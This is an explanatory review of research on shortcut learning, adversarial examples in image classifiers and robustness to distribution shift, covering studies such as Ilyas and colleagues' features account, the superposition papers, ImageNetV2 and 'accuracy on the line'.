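In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (October 2025), Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for shortcuts inside standard image networks. They divided each of four architectures into six consecutive blocks of layers and trained it on a clean dataset and on a skewed one. The spurious cue was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of a photograph, the background in Waterbirds, or gender in CelebA. With the strong version of the digit, ResNet-18's error on clean test images rose from 4.3% to 25.3%.

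To find out which blocks caused the rise, they trained pairs of networks in parallel that shared some blocks but not others. They measured how much a group of blocks "encodes" the shortcut by how much of the extra error disappears when those blocks come from the clean network and the rest train on skewed data. They measured how much the group "forgets" the core feature by how much of the extra error remains when those blocks come from the skewed network and the rest train on clean data.

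No single block accounted for the whole effect. In ResNet-18, the blocks' individual shares of encoding added up to 144% and their shares of forgetting to only 11%, so the blocks' contributions depend on one another. The paper concludes that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the core feature, but its figures for encoding are more mixed. One architecture encoded the digit mainly in its second and third blocks, while another did 72% of this encoding in its fourth block. On CelebA, all four architectures did about 60% of the encoding in their fifth block.

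The result for forgetting is more consistent. Training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error across all four architectures and all three kinds of cue. The layers below must have kept most of the information about the core feature, which agrees with other findings that networks often learn core features but underuse them. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before training on the skewed data, so they did not have to learn the core features from scratch.

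### Which explanations compete?

Several of these accounts describe the same mechanism in different models. Gradient starvation, the statistical skew and Phase II of the XOR proof all depend on confident examples contributing little gradient. The geometric skew, the margin preference of cross-entropy and the memorisation of minority examples all depend on training favouring the smallest weights that fit the data. The example by Puli and colleagues can be read as a case of geometric skew, since fitting 100 exceptions using noise takes smaller weights than fitting all 1,000 examples using the core feature.

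Sagawa and colleagues trace the failure to large models, while Puli and colleagues produce it with fewer parameters than examples. The two results are consistent, because in both cases the failure depends on whether the model can fit the minority without using the core feature. Puli and colleagues' smaller model can do this because its 300 coordinates are enough to memorise 100 exceptions. Memorisation is not necessary, however, since the XOR network is trained on fresh examples at every step and still learns the shortcut.

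The accounts conflict on what longer training does. If the statistical skew is the main cause, or if the XOR simulations are a good guide, more training gradually leads the model to use the core feature. If the max-margin solution uses the shortcut, more training moves the model towards the shortcut. Which of these happens probably depends on the dataset, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism even in the simplest tasks. The findings on complex features also conflict, since Shah and colleagues found that models completely ignored them, while Tsoy and Konstantinov found that models retained core features. Pretraining could plausibly explain the difference, but neither study isolates its effect.

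The evidence is also uneven.

| Explanation | What the main proofs cover | What experiments cover |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Simple analytical examples | Realistic vision, medical and language systems |
| Simplicity bias | Networks with one hidden layer | Synthetic data and composite images |
| Gradient starvation | Linearised networks, two features | Colored MNIST, small photographs, CelebA |
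| Geometric and statistical skews | Linear classifiers | Digits and small photographs, mostly with added cues |
| Margin preference | Linear classifiers | Vision and language tasks, through changes to the loss |
| Memorised minority | Linear classifiers with noise | CelebA and Waterbirds |
| XOR shortcut | Two-layer networks, vanishing $\lambda$ | Simulations with 100 coordinates |

"Easily extracted" also means something different in almost every row: fewer pieces in the boundary, a larger scale, less noise, or one coordinate instead of a product of two. Developers have no common measure for looking at a photograph and predicting which cue a network will learn first. Even on the natural images, the labelled groups may miss some cues that a network uses. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (2021), a follow-up to the work on skews, found that the group labels in standard image benchmarks do not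 fully capture the spurious correlations in them.

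## Why can tiny changes to an input fool a model?

A person can see the grass behind a cow or the ink around a skin lesion. The changes that fool an image classifier can be too small to see at all. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by search and named the altered images "adversarial examples". For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

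$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Finding the smallest change $r$ that makes a neural network give a chosen wrong label is too hard to do exactly, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the wrong label, tuning the weight until the network gave that label. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", including ones that look identical to the originals. The average change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

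Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool a model. On handwritten digits, such changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. The altered digits also transferred, meaning they fooled other networks. Digits altered to fool one network caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller one, while larger random noise caused no errors in it. Some altered digits fooled networks trained on a completely different set of digits, so the weakness cannot be an accident of one training run.

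### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes can fool neural networks because the networks are too linear. Early explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x=\sum_i w_i x_i$ and uses its sign to choose a class. If an attacker adds $\eta$ to the input, the score changes by $w^\top\eta$. If no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can raise the score most by increasing every value with a positive weight and decreasing every value with a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$. With $n$ input values and weights of average magnitude $\bar w$, this raises the score by $\varepsilon \bar w n$.

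A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Let every weight have size 0.01, and change each value by 8/255, or eight brightness steps. If the changes line up with the weights, the score moves by

$$3{,}072\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96 .$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of $n$ random signs typically has size $\sqrt n$, so the score moves by only about

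$$\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017 .$$

The aligned and random changes alter every value by the same amount, but the aligned one has about 55 times the effect. The gap widens with the number of input values, $n$, because the aligned effect grows with $n$ and the random one with $\sqrt n$. This may also explain why a change that fools one model often fools another, since linear models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights.

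Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network by treating it as if it were linear near the input. Their fast gradient sign method changes each input value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. It takes one step, while the 2013 search took many. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on handwritten digits, people can still read the altered images easily, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the same kind of network on digits with random changes of that size hardly helped, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the images altered by the attack.

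High dimension and linearity do not by themselves make a model easy to fool. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, uses for another purpose an example in which images are either all white or all black, with +1 or −1 in every position. If all the weights are +0.01, the scores are about +30.7 and −30.7, and an attack that moves them by 0.96 does not change the predicted class. The attack works only when the score depends on differences between the classes that are tiny in each input value. The linearity argument does not explain why a trained classifier should rely on such differences.

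### From errors in noise to errors nearby

One geometric argument starts from the mistakes that image classifiers make when random noise is added to a picture. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ input values. The total length of the noise is close to $\sigma\sqrt n$, which is 5.54 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 3,072 values. But the component of the noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1, however large $n$ is.

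Now suppose that the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Noise can cross a flat boundary only through the part that points straight at it. A Gaussian quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 0.23 away from the clean image. For an error rate $\mu$, the distance is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

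where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary needs a change of length 0.23, about 24 times shorter than the noise. With only three input values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than most noisy copies.

Real decision boundaries need not be flat, so Ford and colleagues measured both the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error for several networks. To find nearby errors, they used projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Most test images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as a poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at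 a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a prediction that assumes a flat boundary can be far from correct for a single image.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns the noisy copies rather than the clean image. If the error rate in noise is $\mu<\tfrac12$, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary attains this limit, so no other shape keeps errors farther away. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so the only way to push errors much farther from noisy images is to make fewer errors in noise.

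This makes adversarial examples less mysterious, because a classifier can have them without an oddly shaped boundary. However, the errors on noisy inputs still need an explanation.

### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise that objection to the argument from noise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They also dispute the linearity argument, pointing out that some adversarial examples break the assumption of local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. They propose instead that fragile patterns in images really do predict the label, so a classifier trained only for accuracy learns them.

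The definitions are for two classes, with labels $y=\pm1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each input:

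$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with $\gamma=0$, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

A feature can be both very useful and very fragile. Suppose each of 3,072 input values is 0.01 higher than average for one class and 0.01 lower for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. A single value predicts the label only 51.6% of the time. The sum of all the values, each weighted by 0.01, averages ±0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and its sign is right 98.7% of the time. In the notation above, its usefulness is 0.91. But changing every value by 8/255 toward the other class moves the sum by 0.96, which puts nearly every example on the wrong side. Under attack the correlation is −1.95. A classifier can use this feature by adding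 up all 3,072 values, although a person looking at one of the pictures wouldn't notice a shift of 0.01 under so much noise.

Such a feature generalises well to new examples from the same distribution. It is a shortcut only in the sense that an attacker can exploit it. This makes it harder to detect than a model's reliance on the background to recognise a cow, because changing the scenery would not expose it.

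Ilyas and colleagues also analyze two Gaussian classes with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The inverse covariance puts large weights on directions in which the data vary little, because even a slight difference between the means is informative there. An attacker limited by Euclidean distance can move equally far in any direction, and so can exploit those large weights. They prove that, for a given total variance, the extra loss under a version of this attack is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between the distance measure set by the data and the one used to limit the attacker.

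### A dataset with the fragile features filtered out

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a more robust classifier. Nobody can list those features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network that had already been through adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) as a filter. For each training image $x$, they started with a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$ in the robust network's last internal layer. They then gave the adjusted image $x$'s label. The features that the robust network uses now match the label, while any others should come from the random image, which was chosen without regard to the label.

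They trained an ordinary classifier on the filtered images and tested it on normal images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change an image by a total length of 0.25 or 0.5. The percentages below are shares of all test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
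| Ordinary, images filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third row is a control, in which filtering through an ordinary network gives almost no robustness. The gain in the second row therefore comes from which features the filter kept, not from the filtering procedure itself. Stronger attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered the accuracy by no more than two points. The experiment refutes any claim that ordinary training produces fragile classifiers whatever the data. It does not show that the data alone are responsible, and making the filtered set required a robust network. The classifier trained on that set also loses much of the robust network's advantage, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute partly to imperfect generalisation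 and partly to the difference between filtered and normal images.

### Images with the wrong labels

In the second experiment, they kept the fragile features and made the visible ones useless or misleading. For each training image, they chose a target class and made a change of length at most 0.5 that caused an ordinary classifier to assign the image to that class. They then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal photographs with wrong labels.

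When the researchers chose the target class at random, a new classifier trained on this set correctly labelled 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they always chose the next class on the list, so a picture of a cat was labelled "deer". Any classifier that learned from what people see would get normal images systematically wrong, but accuracy on them was still 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

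The new classifier's training data contained no deer labeled "deer", so it can only have learned what predicts "deer" from the alterations. These must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of deer. When the researchers made the alterations with a robust network instead, accuracy in the harsher version fell to 5.8%, and the classifier learned the shifted labels.

The result also suggests that an attack on one classifier should transfer to others trained on similar data, because they should pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the harsher set. Those that did better on normal images were also fooled more often by attacks on the original network.

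The paper acknowledges that these results don't show that every adversarial example works through useful features. They also don't show how heavily a normally trained classifier relies on those features, because the 43.7% accuracy from fragile features alone is far below 95.3%.

### Leaks, distillation and bugs

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) appeared three months later, with six comments and replies to them. Two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had doubted the result at first, but both rebuilt the wrongly labelled datasets and found the same effect.

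Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations also add some robust features. An attack that pushes a picture towards "deer" may make it very slightly more deer-like in ways that people could in principle see. With random labels, nothing counteracts that signal. Goh trained a linear classifier on the randomly labelled set, using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images. More complex robust features might contribute more. On the harsher set, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance, as expected when the visible features point to the wrong class. The 63.3% figure therefore overstates the contribution of fragile features, and the 43.7% figure is more reliable.

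Another possible explanation is that the labels themselves may carry the information, since a trained classifier chose them. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, applied it to the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labeled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concludes that both results are forms of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that their account predicts this kind of distillation, because a second model can learn something useful from the first only if the first relied on useful features. Wallace's experiment shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without altered images. But a network's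 natural mistakes follow visible cues, such as a green background that leads it to predict "frog". In the harsher dataset the visible cues mislead, so they can't be the source of the accuracy.

Nakkiran's comment presents adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. The attack targets one network while trying to keep the answers of ten others unchanged. Each step lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class and the ten networks' average loss for the right one. With changes of at most 8/255 per value, 98.6% of these attacks succeeded against the target network, but only 0.8% also produced the intended wrong class in a newly trained network. For the standard attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

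Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment. The next table gives a new classifier's accuracy on normal test images. The first column uses the true labels, so a high score there means the classifier learned from the alterations. The second uses labels shifted by one class, as in the training set, so a high score there means it learned from what people see in the images.

| How the alterations were made | True labels | Shifted labels |
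|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard attack, length 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, 8/255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, length 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, 8/255 per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new classifier learned nothing about real images from the alterations that did not transfer. The third row also qualifies the original finding, because with that attack the classifier learned more from the visible content than from the alterations.

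The black and white images show how a bug can arise when the data have no fragile features. Nakkiran added slight noise to each pixel and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the classes and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value. A standard network trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost any test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give the opposite answer in small regions close to correct examples. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, later proved more generally that fitting mislabelled training examples makes a classifier vulnerable for any data distribution.

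In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues distinguish "World 1", where adversarial examples exploit a sensitivity that serves no purpose, from "World 2", where they exploit features that the classifier needs for its accuracy. They accept Nakkiran's conclusion that both kinds exist, but argue that removing the purposeless sensitivity would still leave the useful features for an attacker to exploit. They also note that the examples without useful features are the ones that fail to transfer to other models, as their account would predict.

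The weakest part of the account is its definition of useful, non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition, even though its fragile part is uninformative. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because every distribution has such features. The experiment with shifted labels is a stricter test than the definition, because an attack on a mixed feature would change only its useless part, and the classifier would then learn the wrong label from the useful part.

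### Interference between features

The features account locates the weakness in the data. Two papers from 2025 look for it in the way networks store what they have learned. A layer with $d$ neurons can represent more than $d$ features if each feature corresponds to a direction across many neurons and the directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. Let feature $i$ have direction $v_i$, of length 1, and strength $a_i$. Reading out feature $j$ from the layer then gives

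$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on normal inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that natural images never produce. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5. This is the same sum as in the linearity argument, with features in place of pixels.

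Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

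Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, a standard image network, so their evidence there is indirect. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of features. It was more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that features overlap less in those versions. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last layer as normal images did. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot say how much it contributes in real networks. They also interpret the wrong-label experiment differently from Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis argue that a network can learn from the alterations because they activate combinations of useful features that interfere with the target.

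In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predict which input change will best fool a network. In their artificial task, the input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must name the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer internal numbers than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the compression matrix and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the present class and the target class, they predict that the most effective change is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$. The changes found by a standard attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, the class directions did not need to overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without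 also changing the true answer.

The same experiments offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of the attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% did. A stronger pattern of correlation made all the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

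The case is weaker for real photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicts how an attack affects classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers to represent the ten classes, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was then only 58.7%. With ten numbers, the correlation was 0.16. They included only successful attacks in this measurement, so attacks still worked when this kind of interference explained little about them. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

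Testing a network with enough room to keep its features apart might separate the accounts. Such a network should be robust after ordinary training if interference is the main cause, but the extra room should make little difference if the main cause is fragile but useful patterns in the data. Researchers cannot yet run this test cleanly on a real image network because they cannot directly set the amount of superposition in it.

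### Errors, regularities or artefacts?

If a pattern of pixels that no person can see predicts "cat" on new photographs, a classifier that relies on it could be described as making a mistake or as finding something people miss. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes from the 2019 experiments that such features do not come merely from overfitting to one training set. People may miss them because human eyesight is less acute or because the patterns are spread too finely across the whole image. The paper also discusses an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them. The limits of human perception are therefore less clear than the word "imperceptible" implies, although people may guess the computer's label without seeing the object themselves.

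The riddle in the title recalls a puzzle that Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Nakkiran's objection to the 2019 definition has the same structure. For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on inputs that the data never contain, so no amount of data from that distribution can favour one over the other. The preference for the robust feature has to come from the human sense of which pictures are alike. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and describe adversarial examples as a "*human*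 phenomenon".

The paper's subtitle calls for a theory of artefacts, which suggests a third possibility besides error and real regularity. An artefact is a shortcut that comes from how someone made the data, like the metal token in the chest X-rays, and it could also be invisible, like traces of image compression. An error fails on new examples from the same source, an artefact works on those but fails when the source changes, and a regularity in the animals themselves holds in both cases.

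The features in the wrong-label experiment pass the first test, since the 43.7% comes from new images. There is only a hint that they pass the second. Ilyas and colleagues' classifier also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected years after the original. But those researchers drew on the same parent collection of web images and copied the original procedure as closely as they could, so an artefact of that collection would probably be in the new test set too.

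## How is robustness measured, and does ordinary accuracy predict it?

The simplest way to test a model's robustness to natural shift is to collect a new test set in the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They called the new test sets ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which appeared in the wrong-label experiments above.

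To build ImageNetV2, the researchers took candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, following the original search queries and a similar range of upload dates. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

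Every model did worse on the 10,000 new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted their scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%.$$

One possible explanation for the drop in accuracy was overfitting to the test set, because developers had spent years tuning models against the same images. If so, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones, but the slope of 1.11 means they gained more. Given the number of pictures, chance could account for only about one point of the drop. The remaining explanation was some difference between the two sets of pictures. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates and showed that even a small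 difference could matter.

| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would tick a picture. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered out confusing images, while the Flickr candidates still included many. A candidate that eight out of ten workers ticked is therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an original image with the same score. In a simplified model with $n$ workers and one plausible choice of distributions,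 a share $4/(n+4)$ of the "matched" set looks like the unfiltered pool, which is 29% for ten workers.

Engstrom and colleagues showed every picture to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

The correction reduces the estimated effect of collecting new images, but it is consistent with Recht and colleagues' own guess that the new images were slightly harder. It doesn't show that the models are robust to the change, since Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets.

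### Corruptions, renditions and field data

ImageNetV2 was meant to differ from ImageNet as little as possible. Other tests change something on purpose or use a change that has already happened in the world.

- **ImageNet-C** applies 15 kinds of corruption to the original test images, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths.
- **ImageNet-R** contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys.
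- **ObjectNet** consists of photographs that workers took of household objects at home, following instructions to vary the angle, the object's orientation and the room. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- **WILDS** is a suite of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, models learn from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, and the test uses images from 2016 to 2018 and counts only the region of the world with the lowest accuracy. In others, the test images come from new hospitals or new camera traps.

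Synthetic corruptions are easy to produce, and researchers know exactly what they changed. But Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, where large performance gaps remain even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. A good score on ImageNet-C, which uses synthetic corruptions, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform on data from a new hospital.

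Test results can also depend on which models were used to build the test. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores climb steeply among more accurate models. This abrupt change comes from the filtering, so it is weak evidence of how robustness changes with accuracy in general.

### Accuracy on the line

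The straight line in the ImageNetV2 results turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They first put both through the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as one from 90% to 93.8%. The points then lay close to a line:

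$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+b.$$

For ImageNetV2, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996 across 219 models, so the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For the satellite images, it was 0.984 across 162 models. Neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all fell on the same line for CIFAR-10. Longer training, a different model size or more data from the same source only moved a model along the line.

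Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit of a classifier's accuracy is linear in its skill $s$. On two test sets with different values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the probits are two linear functions of the same skill, so each is a linear function of the other. This result depends on the assumption that one number describes a classifier's ability on both test sets.

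Miller and colleagues derive a line differently, for two classes of normally distributed data whose means move when the distribution shifts. Part of that movement is in a random direction, which in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed classifier's weights, so it affects all classifiers about equally. This holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned.

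### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a model's accuracy on the shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness, because any improvement in ordinary accuracy raises it. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

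$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)).$$

Two of the models that Recht and colleagues tested are enough to fit a rough line. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the original ImageNet images and 44.0% on the new ones, and the best network scored 82.9% and 72.2%. In probits these are the points (0.164, −0.151) and (0.950, 0.589), which give $a=0.94$ and $b=-0.305$. A third network, ResNet-152, scored 78.3% on the original images. The line predicts 66.7% for it on the new ones, close to its actual score of 67.0%.

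Now take two hypothetical models that Taori and colleagues use to motivate the definition, and measure them against this line.

| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy on the line, $\beta$ | Effective robustness, $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 68.7% | +6.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 81.6% | −5.6 points |

Model B is one point more accurate than the other model on the shifted images, so a developer choosing between them for those conditions should pick B. But B's accuracy dropped more than its standard accuracy predicts. Effective robustness is more useful for judging methods, because it separates those that reduce the accuracy lost to a shift from those that make a model more accurate in general.

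Effective robustness ($\rho$) can also mislead by itself, since a method can raise it while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings to a given model. For example, in a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Their average relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points, which means that adversarial training lowered accuracy on this test on average.

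On the recollected and rephotographed test sets, few methods moved a model off the line. Most of the accurate models above it had trained on far more data than ImageNet, and even their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. Extra data did not guarantee a gain, as another network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23.

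### When the line flattens or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern. In a WILDS task on breast cancer, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. This is another case of underspecification, like the copies of one network that differed only in their random seed. Gaussian noise also broke the pattern on CIFAR-10, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

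Label noise can reverse the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious cue to the label. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate out of distribution, despite the spurious cue. When the researchers corrupted the labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones, networks that were more accurate in distribution were less accurate out of distribution. Stopping the training early or regularising more strongly restored a positive correlation, though a weaker one.

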